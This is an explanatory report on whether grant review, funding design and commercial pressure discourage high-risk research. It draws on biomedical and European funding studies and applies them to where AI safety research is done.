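# How Funding, Peer Review and Commercial Pressure Affect High-Risk AI Safety Research

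## What counts as high-risk research, and where is AI safety research done?

AI safety research is meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. In one part of it, alignment research, researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Like most scientists, AI safety researchers need funding, and they usually need their colleagues' approval. Experts may review a proposal to decide whether to fund it, and other experts may review the finished results to decide whether a conference or journal should publish them.

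Some researchers complain that these filters and the priorities of AI companies keep the most capable people away from risky projects that could matter most. Others reply that the filters mostly stop bad work, and that nobody can reliably identify exceptional researchers in advance. Economists have studied the same disagreement in other sciences, especially biomedicine, so most of the concepts and many of the examples in this report come from those fields.

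### Risk, novelty and breakthroughs

High-risk research has a wide range of possible results, with a large chance of failure and a small chance of something very valuable. In everyday use, "risk" means something closer to danger. In *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, Franzoni and Stephan (2021) warn against borrowing too much from finance, because a failed experiment usually leaves the field where it was, while a bad investment can lose money. They treat the time and money spent on research as the price of a lottery ticket, and the worst ordinary outcome as zero. Research that could hurt patients or the public is an exception, which is relevant to AI safety because the field studies dangerous systems.

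A project can fail because the idea is wrong. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, give the example of early cancer immunotherapy, when it looked very hard to attack tumour cells and spare healthy tissue. A project can also fail because the team cannot carry out a sound idea. The physicists who proposed IceCube, a neutrino detector in the ice at the South Pole, expected to find bubble-free ice at around 500 metres and were wrong by 1,000 metres, though the detector did eventually work. A rival may get there first. In the late 1970s, the biotechnology company Genentech and the University of California, San Francisco raced to make insulin with recombinant DNA. Sometimes the work succeeds but peers do not value the result. Ignaz Semmelweis had evidence for handwashing in the mid-19th century, but it contradicted what established doctors believed.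 More funding can help a team deal with a technical problem such as unexpected ice, but it would not have helped Semmelweis.

Novelty, or how far a project departs from earlier work, is separate from how likely the project is to fail. An archaeologist who digs at a site that colleagues have already identified will almost certainly find objects nobody has studied. James Allison took a large risk by continuing with a familiar subject. He had spent most of his career on one immune receptor, CTLA-4, and kept studying it as clinicians grew sceptical of immunotherapy and drug companies lost interest. The resulting drug won US approval in 2011, and Allison shared a Nobel Prize in 2018.

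Official definitions often combine the two ideas. An OECD working paper, *Quantitative indicators for high-risk/high-reward research*, characterises such research by how basic, general and novel it is. The Research Council of Norway's *Stepping up funding of high-risk/high-gain research* lists both unconventional methods and uncertain outcomes as sources of risk. The distinction matters in practice because, in Azoulay and Greenblatt's data on US biomedical grants, riskier grants won renewal less often than others, while more novel grants won it more often.

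A breakthrough is a result that opens new lines of science or technology, and people can recognise one only afterwards. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, stress that neither risk nor novelty is necessary or sufficient for one. For example, the Human Genome Project was almost certain to succeed when it began in 1990, and the main uncertainty was whether 15 years would be enough. Risk and breakthroughs are still somewhat connected. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) reports that, in biomedicine and chemistry, top-cited papers and papers by prizewinners use rare, risky strategies more often than typical papers do. But that comparison includes only published work, so it leaves out scientists who tried the same strategies and had nothing to publish.

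### Why a funder can afford a gamble that a researcher cannot

Suppose 20 researchers each take a safe project that yields 1 unit of value, for a total of 20. Another 20 each take a risky project that has a 5% chance of yielding 40 units and otherwise yields nothing. Each risky project yields 0.05 × 40 = 2 units on average, so the risky set yields 40 on average, twice as much as the safe set. But the chance that all 20 risky projects fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 risky projects, that chance falls to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

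Which group is more productive depends on the measure. The risky group's average output is twice as high, and in the 64% of cases where it produces any result, its best result is worth 40 times as much as the other group's. But the other group has 20 successful projects, while the risky group typically has one. Real research outcomes are lopsided in a similar way, with many modest advances and a few enormous ones. Somebody who thinks one good alignment method would be worth more than a thousand decent papers will look at the best result, while somebody who needs dependable safety tests of next month's model will care more about the average and the failures.

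The example favours the risky set only because a success is worth 40. At 20 the two sets are equal, and at 10 the risky set is worse. In financial markets, prices adjust until riskier assets promise higher returns. Franzoni and Stephan point out that science has no such mechanism, so a project can be both risky and poor value. A real funder also wouldn't be given the 5% figure, and in a really new area even experts would be guessing at it.

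A funder that backs 100 of these projects has about a 12% chance of doing worse than if it had backed 100 safe ones. A researcher with a single project has a 95% chance of ending up with nothing, and may lose a job over it. Paying researchers the same whether or not they succeed would protect them, but Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, use a mathematical model to show why this is difficult. The scientific community sees results but not effort, so it can't tell a risky project that failed from a lack of work. Paying people regardless of results gives them no reason to work hard, while paying for results leads them to pick safe projects. In the model, very large rewards for major discoveries would draw people into riskier work and speed up science, but would leave the researchers worse off.

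Gross and Bergstrom assume that each researcher runs one study, which may be too pessimistic for AI. Someone who can run four cheap projects a year can run 20 in five years, and so gets some of the protection a funder gets from backing many projects. But this protection depends on the projects failing independently. If all 100 projects rest on the same mistaken assumption, they fail together. Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that AI safety research is concentrated in a few clusters of ideas. If that is right, funders in this field are less protected than the number of their grants suggests.

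Funders also need to spread risk across the projects they support. Franzoni and Veugelers note that grant panels generally judge proposals one by one, which leaves no room for this. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, tries to work differently. In ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26*, its chair calls maintaining the agency's appetite for risk one of the board's most important jobs and describes redirecting money when things do not work out.

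How a funder pays also determines who carries the risk. Project funding pays for a specified plan of work, while person funding goes to a chosen researcher, who then decides what to work on. The usual example of person funding is the long grants of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a biomedical charity. In AI safety, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences offers project funding. It pays for multi-year projects as a series of one-year gifts, and each further year depends on progress towards the goals in the proposal (*Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). This limits how much Schmidt Sciences can lose on a failed project. But a researcher whose risky idea hasn't worked after a year may lose further funding, unless the funder's staff count an honest negative result as progress.

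### Where people do AI safety research

Until recently, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", as the AI professor David Krueger put it to Transformer, and the people who worried about it built their own organisations. Universities, nonprofits, government institutes and companies now do this work.

University researchers generally rely on grants for students, computing and experiments. US federal agencies have limited interest in funding alignment research, according to Transformer, so private foundations matter a good deal. Ohio State's *Event Recap* of a session for its faculty covers two of them, Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Researchers answer both to funders, who review their proposals and expect progress reports, and to conference reviewers, who judge their papers. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify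 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that the share on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

Doctoral students also answer to a supervisor. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about what stops people from running studies with human participants, a narrower subject than risk. One interviewee, a student, planned to "shoehorn in" the important questions while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary AI research. On a scale from 0 to 4, survey respondents rated lack of time at 2.6 and lack of funding at 2.3, but the effect on their careers at only 0.9. One interviewee could not run a $300,000 study after losing a major grant. Another estimated that computational work costs less than $1,000 a paper.

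Nonprofits such as Apollo Research, Redwood Research and METR depend mainly on donors. METR, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, accepts no money from AI companies, but it uses free access to their models and has a small contract with the European AI Office. Donors to these nonprofits often fund an organisation and let its staff choose the experiments, which is closer to person funding than most university grants are. Staff can publish on their own site or on a forum such as LessWrong without waiting for a conference, and readers review the work afterwards. METR has to produce public measurements of what AI agents can do and public assessments of particular companies' risks. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder named hiring as the central constraint on doing more and complained of "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies.

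Government institutes work for officials first. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its job is to test leading models for the government, advise it on emerging risks and research remedies. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that the institute keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, so much of it never goes to outside reviewers. The institute advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The Star reports that its researchers do not receive information about how companies train their top models. Both may be right if the institute has better access than an outsider but still only partial access.

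Frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable models, pay their safety researchers directly and well. According to Transformer, the average computer science PhD stipend is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Managers set the priorities, researchers have to deliver work that fits them, and the company can review papers before release. In return, researchers can get computing power and models unavailable to outsiders, although some employees report having little more access than academics. Jacob Hilton, who did research at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled being "relatively well-insulated" from commercial aims and suspected that this would be harder now.

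Funding crosses all these boundaries. The University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* advertises a 2026 call on the risks of many interacting AI agents, jointly funded by Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org. Through such funding, a university professor can end up working to a company's priorities. The AI Security Institute is also one of METR's donors.

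### Three claims inside one complaint

The complaint about review and commercial pressure bundles together three claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

If review rejects risky work, a risky proposal should have a lower chance of funding than an otherwise similar safe one. This difference is the risk penalty. Finding a penalty would not show that reviewers are mistaken. Azoulay and Greenblatt allow that some of the extra scrutiny may be deserved, since researchers can be overconfident about their own ideas. Counting rejections also misses the proposals that nobody wrote. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists funded by Fast Grants, a rapid funding programme, in which 78% said they would change their research significantly if the demands of grant agencies did not constrain them. They might not do so in practice.

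Showing that commercial aims divert safety research would require evidence of researchers who drop, delay or avoid safety projects because of their employer's business, and who would have pursued them elsewhere. Evidence that company research looks practical is not enough, since companies may simply hire practical people. Bo and colleagues interviewed a manager at a nonprofit who worried that companies have an incentive to make their models look robust. That concern is a reason to investigate, but it comes from someone outside the companies.

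*Exceptional researchers lose most.* An exceptional researcher is someone whose best work is worth far more than a typical colleague's, whether or not anybody could have predicted it. If a penalty on risky proposals applies equally to everyone, it does not show that exceptional researchers fare worse in review. Franzoni and Veugelers report that applicants to the European Research Council, a large public funder, were at a disadvantage if they had a record of highly novel work, even when they were among the most cited. Azoulay and Greenblatt, however, found that the risk penalty was larger for novice investigators, some of whom may be exceptional but have no record yet to prove it. Even an equal penalty could lose the most value when it falls on exceptional researchers. If one proposal has a 5% chance of producing 400 units of value and another has a 5% chance of producing 40, rejecting the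 first loses ten times as much expected value, but a funder can act on this only if someone can tell the two proposals apart beforehand.

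## How can a careful grant panel end up rejecting risky proposals?

A risky proposal can lose at several points in grant review even if nobody on the panel dislikes risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of life-science research, is a good example because its procedure is public and many other funders do something similar. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) describe how it worked at the time in *Choose Your Moments*. Two to five reviewers read a proposal closely, rated five aspects of it, such as the approach and the investigator, and then gave it an overall impact score from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). No formula connected the ratings to the overall score. NIH ranked proposals by their average overall score and dropped the weakest before the panel met (Stephan and Franzoni, 2023, *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH*). The panel of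 about 20 people discussed the rest, and its members gave final scores. NIH averaged these and funded proposals in order until the money ran out, departing from that order about 5% of the time.

### One score for two very different projects

Suppose one project has a 5% chance of a result worth 100, and another has a 90% chance of a result worth 5. Their expected values are 0.05 × 100 = 5 and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A reviewer who scores them by expected value gives them nearly the same score, so the panel can't see that one might produce a result 20 times as valuable as the other. Franzoni and Stephan blame the scoring form, on which reviewers give a single number instead of rating separately how valuable a success would be and how likely it is.

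A funder that cares only about expected value loses nothing here, since 5 is still higher than 4.5, but one that wants to fund some long shots can't find them. The bigger worry is that some reviewers never calculate the expected value. Franzoni and Stephan suspect that reviewers often read a small chance of success as "this won't work" and then ignore how valuable success would be. When NIH was funding work on protein structures, which starts from a crystal of the protein, applicants used to say, "No crystal, no grant." Franzoni and Veugelers report that in their overall scores, reviewers give a proposal's methods about twice as much weight as its potential impact.

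A panel can reject risky proposals even when its reviewers are not timid. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, had reviewers score mock evaluations and found that a proposal's risks predicted the scores better than its strengths did, while the reviewers' own tolerance for risk did not predict them. In *Peer reviewers' dilemmas*, an interview study in the medical humanities and social sciences, one reviewer admitted to having been harsh on a "terrifically exciting project" because they feared the applicant would be overwhelmed by data.

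Franzoni and Stephan would ask reviewers to estimate a project's value and its probability of success separately, and a computer would multiply them. The computer could also report the spread of outcomes, which in the example is a standard deviation of about 22 for the long shot and 1.5 for the safe project. Reviewers would estimate the value and probability of side benefits too, such as what the IceCube drillers learned about deep ice. The paper's formula counts twice the case where the main result and the side benefit both occur, but adding up each one's value times its probability is enough. The method depends on good probability estimates, and the computer would treat a 20% based on the success rate of similar projects the same as a 20% that felt about right. As of 2023, no funder had used the method.

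### Averaging and the funding line

Suppose 10 is now the best score and proposals need an average of 7. A proposal scored 7, 7 and 7 passes, but one scored 10, 8 and 2 averages 6.7 and fails, even though two of the three reviewers scored it above 7.

When money gets tight and the funding line rises, proposals that split reviewers become much harder to fund, even if every reviewer thinks as before. This happens when a panel averages scores on a scale with a ceiling, because a low score becomes harder to offset as the line nears the top. If the maximum is 10, two 10s are enough to make up for a 2 when the line is 7, but it takes seven 10s when the line is 9. Disagreement alone doesn't lead to rejection. With the line at 7, a proposal with scores of 10, 6 and 6 passes with an average of 7.3, although two of the three reviewers scored it below the line.

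Scientists would apparently choose differently. Carson and colleagues showed NIH-funded biomedical researchers real project abstracts with invented review scores and asked which they would fund. On average, the researchers accepted a mean score 0.1 points lower for each extra unit of variance. At that rate, a project scored 10, 8 and 2 would comfortably beat one scored 7, 7 and 7, though this extrapolates from a nine-point scale and much larger panels. In a second experiment, researchers whose budgets shrank cut the high-variance projects first, and those whose budgets grew did not noticeably add such projects. The choices were hypothetical, and the experiments did not test whether the disputed projects would have turned out better.

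### When the panel meets

If the 10, 8, 2 proposal survives the early cut, its supporters get a chance to explain their scores, but discussion can still lower its average. Stephan and Franzoni cite an experiment by Lane and colleagues in which reviewers tended to lower their scores after seeing a colleague's lower score, with no sign that they raised them after seeing a higher one. If both supporters lower their scores by two points and the critic's score doesn't change, the average drops from 6.7 to 5.3.

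*Understanding conservatism in grant peer review* (Oxley, 2025) draws on observations of 75 panels and interviews with 82 panellists at five funders. Panellists focused more on faults than on potential, and discussion tended to make this worse. So did instructions that equated a top score with a faultless proposal. When few applications could win, panellists came to see their job as eliminating applications. Franzoni and Veugelers report that at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, reviewers scored novel proposals as highly as conventional ones, and the novel proposals fell behind only after the panel met.

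Some of this lopsidedness is sensible. If one reviewer finds a fatal error that the others missed, the others should lower their scores, and a brilliant feature rarely rescues a proposal. But a risky proposal also gives reviewers more non-fatal problems to object to, such as an untried method or missing preliminary data.

Funders can make the problem worse by rewarding agreement. The US National Science Foundation once piloted a system in which applicants reviewed one another and could earn a bonus for review quality. *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (2013) points out that such a bonus discourages reviewers from backing a high-risk proposal if they expect the group to dislike it.

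### Gross and Bergstrom's model

Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, explain caution without relying on any of these mechanisms. Their model, which is separate from their later one about effort, assumes that research is valuable when it changes what scientists believe. Scientists start with different beliefs and know roughly how their colleagues' beliefs vary. They agree on what each possible result would mean, and they update rationally. An experiment's expected value is the average value of the belief changes its possible outcomes would cause, weighted by the probability of each outcome. This value depends on whose probabilities are used and whose changes in belief are counted.

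One example is an experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars. In the field, 70% of people are almost certain there is no life and 30% are almost certain there is. Learning that you were wrong is worth 1, and learning that you were right is worth 0.

| Who judges the experiment | Whose probabilities | Whose beliefs must change | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scientist who is only curious | The scientist's | The scientist's | 0 |
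| A scientist who wants to publish | The scientist's | Colleagues' | 0.3 if the scientist expects no life, 0.7 if the scientist expects life |
| Grant reviewers who think of their own learning | The reviewers' | The reviewers' | 0 |
| Grant reviewers who think of the whole field | The reviewers' | Colleagues' | 0.42 on average |

The 0.42 is (0.7 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.7). It is also the average value across all the scientists who might want to publish, so reviewers who consider the whole field don't undervalue the experiment overall. Scientists with the minority view lose out because they expect to surprise 70% of their colleagues, but reviewers don't share that expectation.

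The gap is wider for a scientist who disagrees with everyone. Suppose a scientist thinks a claim is 90% likely to be true, all the reviewers think it is 20% likely, and an experiment would settle it. In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical examples, the value of settling a question is the square of the change in the reviewers' belief. If the claim is true, their belief moves from 0.2 to 1, which is worth 0.8² = 0.64. If it is false, their belief moves from 0.2 to 0, which is worth 0.2² = 0.04. The scientist therefore expects the experiment to be worth (0.9 × 0.64) + (0.1 × 0.04) = 0.58, while the reviewers expect (0.2 × 0.64) + (0.8 × 0.04) = 0.16. Settling a question to which each reviewer gives a 50% chance is worth 0.5² = 0.25 to everyone, because the reviewers' belief moves by 0.5 whatever the answer. The scientist would therefore rather test the unpopular claim, while the reviewers would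 rather fund the 50% question.

Reviewing work after it is done removes the obstacle, because reviewers no longer have to guess the result. A scientist who expects to be right can run the experiment and surprise them. But most experiments are not conclusive, and colleagues who are nearly certain that a claim is false will dismiss a surprising result as a fluke. Even a scientist who cares only about publication therefore does best with claims that colleagues doubt but haven't ruled out.

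A proposal is "risky" in this argument because its claim is unpopular, but the scientist making the claim doesn't consider it a gamble. If everybody agreed that a project had a 5% chance, the scientist and the reviewers would calculate the same value for it, both before and after the work. So the model explains why panels turn down contrarians, but not why they would turn down an agreed long shot. It also can't be used to determine who is right. If 20% is the accurate figure, the experiment is worth 0.16 and the panel chose well.

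The assumption that everyone interprets evidence the same way seems doubtful in a young field. Two alignment researchers who disagree about whether a result from a small model applies to a large one could change their beliefs in different ways after seeing the same experiment, or not change them at all. Gross and Bergstrom concede that in a heated controversy, reviewers may prefer results that confirm their existing views, in which case reviewing completed work wouldn't favor contrarians either. They also leave out competition for limited grants, and they compare questions of similar importance. An important enough idea might deserve a test even if everyone doubts it, as with a credible antiviral for COVID-19.

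There is little direct evidence for the model. In the Fast Grants survey, 44% of respondents said that with steady, unconstrained funding they would pursue hypotheses others consider unlikely, which fits the model but is less than half of them. The model also makes a testable prediction, that journals that accept studies based on their design, before any results exist, should attract more cautious questions, as grant panels do. It suggests a simple change too, which is to have reviewers judge proposals by what the field would learn. They would then fund experiments that could settle controversies, which they will avoid if they consider only what they personally would learn. Gross and Bergstrom say that funders often don't tell reviewers which of these to judge.

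### How applicants and funders respond

Applicants can anticipate that panels will reject risky proposals. Franzoni and Veugelers report that early-career applicants to the European Research Council who were rejected but could reapply went on to produce less novel work than successful applicants, apparently because they were preparing safer proposals. A panel can therefore end up with few risky proposals to reject. Those it does see may come from unusually confident applicants or have unusually good evidence, so comparing their success rate with that of other proposals could understate the problem.

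Other applicants disguise what they are doing. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* compares large project grants with research prizes and finds that grant-winners had put risky elements around a safer core, so their failure would not endanger the whole project. Some scientists use an earlier grant to get a new idea working before they propose it, which only helps those who have one. Researchers interviewed for *Rethinking success, integrity, and culture in research (part 2)* had heard of people winning money for work they had already finished and spending it on something new. They thought this was a problem, though it lets some risky research go ahead. It also means a funder can't tell from its own files how much risk it is paying for.

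Funders usually judge proposals one at a time, and dividing the work among many panels makes this worse. NIH has more than 150 standing panels. If each funded one project with a 5% chance of success, NIH could expect seven or eight successes. But any given panel's project would probably fail, so a panel that worries about its own record is in much the same position as a researcher with a single project.

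Choosing a portfolio instead has its own drawbacks. Franzoni and Veugelers note that a panel might have to turn down a good proposal to keep the portfolio balanced, which the applicant could fairly resent. Panels would also have to judge whether projects are likely to fail together, which is hard when the projects have little in common.

### The case for averaging

The reviewer who gave the 10 may have been wrong. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, describes the possibility that each reviewer's score is the panel's average judgement plus that reviewer's error. If so, a golden ticket, which lets one reviewer fund a proposal over the panel's objections, would fund a proposal because of that reviewer's error.

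A made-up example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose the true quality of proposals varies around 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and each reviewer's score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. Averaging three reviews cuts the typical error from 2 to about 1.2, while the highest of three scores overstates true quality by about 1.7 points on average, just because it is the highest. The best estimate of quality is 5.9 for the 7, 7, 7 proposal and 5.7 for the 10, 8, 2 one. Once you know the average, the 10 adds no information. The lone critic's 2 is probably wrong too, but the average already allows for that. The panel is right to choose 7, 7, 7, though there is only about a 55% chance that it picked the better proposal.

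Real scores seem to contain a lot of error. Wang cites a reanalysis of Australian grants in which 59% of the 620 winners would sometimes have lost with a different set of reviewers. Wang also cites a study in which the average of reviewers' scores predicted a funding board's decisions much better than any single reviewer's score, with little gain beyond four reviewers. That study doesn't show that average scores predict which research will lead to discoveries. Wang's own test uses rejected papers from a large machine-learning conference, which brings it closer to AI safety than most of this evidence. Papers with the best average scores later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than papers picked for having one unusually keen reviewer. However, these were finished papers rather than proposals, and the result is about average citations. Relying on one keen reviewer could produce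 worse results on average and still be a better way to find the rare huge success.

Averaging works best if quality is a single number and all the reviewers are equally good at guessing it. If only one reviewer understands the method, that reviewer's score should count for more, whether it was the 10 or the 2. Disagreement might also be a sign of risk. Gallo and Schmaling found that riskier mock proposals received more scattered scores. But Wang cites a study of 49 journals in which reviewers disagreed about equally over novel and conventional papers, so a funder can't find novelty just by looking for disagreement.

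Averaging also removes only the errors that reviewers make independently. If all 20 members of a panel treat a 5% chance as zero, their average will be just as wrong.

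## Does grant review penalise risk in practice?

The best way to measure a risk penalty would be to take every proposal a funder received and check whether it rejected the risky ones more often. Outsiders can rarely do this. According to Azoulay and Greenblatt, NIH doesn't normally share rejected applications with researchers, and it destroys individual reviewers' scores to protect confidentiality, so even its own staff see only averages. Most studies therefore measure risk indirectly, and several measure novelty instead.

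### Renewals at the US National Institutes of Health

Azoulay and Greenblatt avoided the problem of missing applications by studying renewals. Scientists who run their own laboratories commonly depend on an NIH grant called the R01. When a grant runs out, they can compete to renew it, and a panel judges both their progress and their new plan. Azoulay and Greenblatt collected data on 103,164 rounds of R01 funding from 1980 to 2015, 45% of which were renewed. They used the papers each project produced to estimate how risky it had been.

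The table uses the February 2025 text. It shows, in percentage points, how far renewal rates at the safest and riskiest ends of each scale differed from the rate in between. The comparison adjusts for the scientist's age, citations and earlier funding, and for the institution, panel and year.

| Measure | A grant counts as riskier if | Safest tenth | Riskiest tenth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | its most and least cited papers are far apart in the citation rankings | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
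| Disruption | later papers cite its most disruptive paper but not the work that paper built on | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | its papers combine keywords that the scientist had not combined in the previous five years | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| Standing out | its papers combine keywords that no other grantee of the same panel was combining that year | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

These differences are large, given that fewer than half of all grants win renewal. But more than half of each gap, and about 80% of the gap for disruption, comes from the safest grants doing unusually well. The most disruptive grants also did better than those just below them. NIH panels seem to favour predictable work more than they penalise the riskiest projects. A scientist would have about as much reason to worry about choosing an ordinary project over a very safe one as about choosing a gamble over an ordinary project.

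The penalty appears across NIH's institutes and stayed about the same size over the 35 years, so one unusual panel or period can't explain it. The bigger problem is that the measures are based on results. A cautious laboratory that happens to publish one weak paper looks risky on the first measure, while a risky project that failed without producing any papers is missing from the data.

Azoulay and Greenblatt have since rewritten their abstract. They still report markedly lower renewal rates on all four measures, but they now define risk taking as choosing in advance to work on something whose possible outcomes vary more widely, or are less well understood, than those of the alternatives. This definition fits pivoting well, but fits extreme outcomes and disruption less well because both depend on later citations by other people.

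A grant may also end because the scientist never applied to renew it, but this probably doesn't account for many of the grants that ended. In 2015 NIH funded 34.5% of renewal applications, and 35.9% of the grants in the study won renewal that year. If many scientists had not applied, the study's rate should be well below NIH's.

Azoulay and Greenblatt do not claim to have shown that risk causes the lower renewal rate. Riskier scientists might differ in ways the data don't capture, although by a standard statistical test these hidden differences would have to matter more than all the measured ones to explain the result away. Another check, which is easier to interpret, looked at scientists who had told NIH in their original application that they would move into unfamiliar territory, and whose panel had agreed to fund it. Those who did so had about as much trouble getting renewed as scientists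 who changed direction without announcing it.

The study can't show what happens when a scientist first applies. Azoulay and Greenblatt regard their estimates as a lower bound, because the riskiest proposals may have been rejected at that stage and never entered the data. There is more room for a penalty on risk there, since NIH funded only 16.1% of applications for new R01s in 2015. But the argument assumes that the first panel penalises risk too, which nobody outside NIH can check. Azoulay (2023) asked NIH to use its own application records to find out.

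### Experiments with reviewers

Experimenters can study losing proposals as well as winning ones. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment inside a medical school's real competition for grants on an endocrine disease. The researchers recruited 142 faculty members to review 150 proposals, which were assigned at random. Each reviewer judged 15 proposals without knowing who had written them, for a total of 2,130 reviews. The researchers measured novelty by how many of a proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature.

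More novel proposals got lower scores. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150. Reviewers' doubts about feasibility could explain only a minority of this drop. Boudreau and colleagues also looked for signs that reviewers were protecting their own work from competition, and concluded that reviewers had more likely struggled to understand unfamiliar ideas. Franzoni and Veugelers add that the drop came mainly from the most novel proposals, so moderately unusual ones may have been penalised little.

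Reviewers were assigned at random, so harsher reviewers don't explain the novel proposals' lower scores. The novel proposals may still have been worse, because applicants chose how novel to be. The penalty remained after Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for quality in several ways, but nobody knows which of the 150 ideas would have worked. The reviewers also never met as a panel.

Gallo and Schmaling's experiment tests the effect of risk more directly. In it, 605 experienced reviewers (Wang's figure) read invented comments from a colleague who had supposedly studied the proposal. The experimenters varied how many risks and weaknesses the comments described, and where the risks came from. Risks affected the scores more than strengths did, and because the experimenters controlled the risks, a hidden flaw in the proposals can't explain this. But the reviewers had no proposal to read and no money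 to award. A colleague's list of risks also resembles a list of criticisms, and reviewers might have been more forgiving if they had found the same risks themselves.

Carson and colleagues' result is compatible with this one, although it seems to be the opposite. The scientists in their experiment would accept a slightly lower average score for a project that divided reviewers. Azoulay and Greenblatt point out that the experiment varied the scores and did not measure the risk of the proposals. A project with widely scattered scores has at least one enthusiast, while one with a long list of risks may have none. The participants may therefore like a controversial project without liking one that everybody expects to fail.

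### Real competitions in Europe

Feliciani and colleagues compared how novel and conventional proposals fared in panel meetings at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder. Franzoni and Veugelers report that the study covers ten years of applications and compares proposals in the same call, with the same budget and the same average score before the meeting. Novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded, against an overall success rate of 21.4%. Out of 1,000 novel proposals, the panels therefore turned down 15 to 20 that they would probably have funded had they been conventional.

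The penalty is fairly small, but it is hard to attribute to the individual reviewers because the comparison holds their average score constant. It arose in the meeting, whether from caution or from real flaws that panellists pointed out to one another. This study also measured novelty, so it doesn't show how the panels treated conventional proposals that were likely to fail.

The European Research Council (ERC) should be the funder most open to risky work, because the European Union set it up in 2007 with the motto "high risk/high gain" and reminded its panels of this at an introductory meeting. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) studied a sample of 10,036 applications from the ERC's first seven years. They had neither the proposals nor the scores, so they looked at the applicants' earlier papers. They counted an applicant as a risk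 taker if at least one paper from the previous five years was among the most novel 1% in its field, based on whether it cited combinations of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Such papers are unusually likely to become highly cited and also unusually likely to be ignored.

The raw success rates show no strong sign of a penalty. Scientists who publish a lot are more likely both to have written at least one very novel paper and to win grants. The penalty appears when Veugelers and colleagues compare applicants who have similar numbers of papers and share a country, field and career stage. They estimate that an applicant who would otherwise have a 10% chance of funding has about a 7% chance after writing a very novel paper. The estimate hardly changes when they account for whether the applicant also had a highly cited paper.

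Highly cited applicants with a novel paper did better than applicants with neither, but worse than highly cited applicants without a novel paper. Most of this disadvantage arose in the first stage, when panels had only a short proposal and a CV for each applicant and had 100 to 200 applications to review. In the second stage, when the panel had the full proposal and outside reviews, the disadvantage was too small to detect. For applicants without a highly cited paper, the penalty for novelty appeared in the second stage instead. So a good citation record seems to help a novel scientist most when reviewers have time to read the proposal.

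Veugelers and colleagues conclude that the penalty is larger for early-career applicants, but the difference is not very convincing. By their estimates, a 10% chance falls to about 6.8% for early-career applicants and 7.3% for established ones, and the margins of error are wide enough that the two penalties could be equal. The published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), replaces "risky" with "novel", which describes the measure better. Veugelers and colleagues also report that the penalty was stronger outside the top host institutions. Franzoni and Veugelers think this suggests that panels will tolerate an unusual young scientist if a trusted institution has already taken a chance on them.

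Companies may be no more willing than public funders to back risky research. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite Krieger and Nanda's 2022 study of how a global drug company divided money among its research projects as evidence that evaluators put a lot of weight on feasibility. A company may have more reason than a public funder to tolerate a high failure rate, because it can keep the profits from a successful gamble. Evidence from one drug company is limited, but it suggests that the preference for feasible projects does not come only from having to answer to taxpayers.

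### Why novelty helps in one study and hurts in others

Azoulay and Greenblatt found a reward for novelty in the February 2025 text that was about as large as the penalty for risk. Other studies found a penalty for novelty. For example, Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2019) found in *Does it pay to do novel science?* that scientists with a record of novel research were more likely to apply to a Swiss programme, but got lower ratings and were less likely to win grants.

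Timing could explain much of this difference. Boudreau and colleagues' reviewers judged ideas that nobody had tried. An NIH renewal panel sees a new idea after it has produced papers (the study leaves out grants that produced none), when much of the risk has gone. If reviewers are wary of new ideas mainly because they might not work, they should mark them down in proposals and reward them at renewal, as the two studies found. This explanation also fits Gross and Bergstrom's argument that reviewing finished work encourages bolder science than reviewing plans.

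The studies also measure novelty differently. Boudreau and colleagues counted keyword pairs that had never appeared in the literature, while Azoulay and Greenblatt counted pairs that had first appeared within the previous three years. A laboratory's proposal to use a popular new technique two years after its invention is novel by the second measure but not the first, though it carries little risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that even cautious funders like this kind of novelty, because they can say they support new ideas while rarely having to explain a failure.

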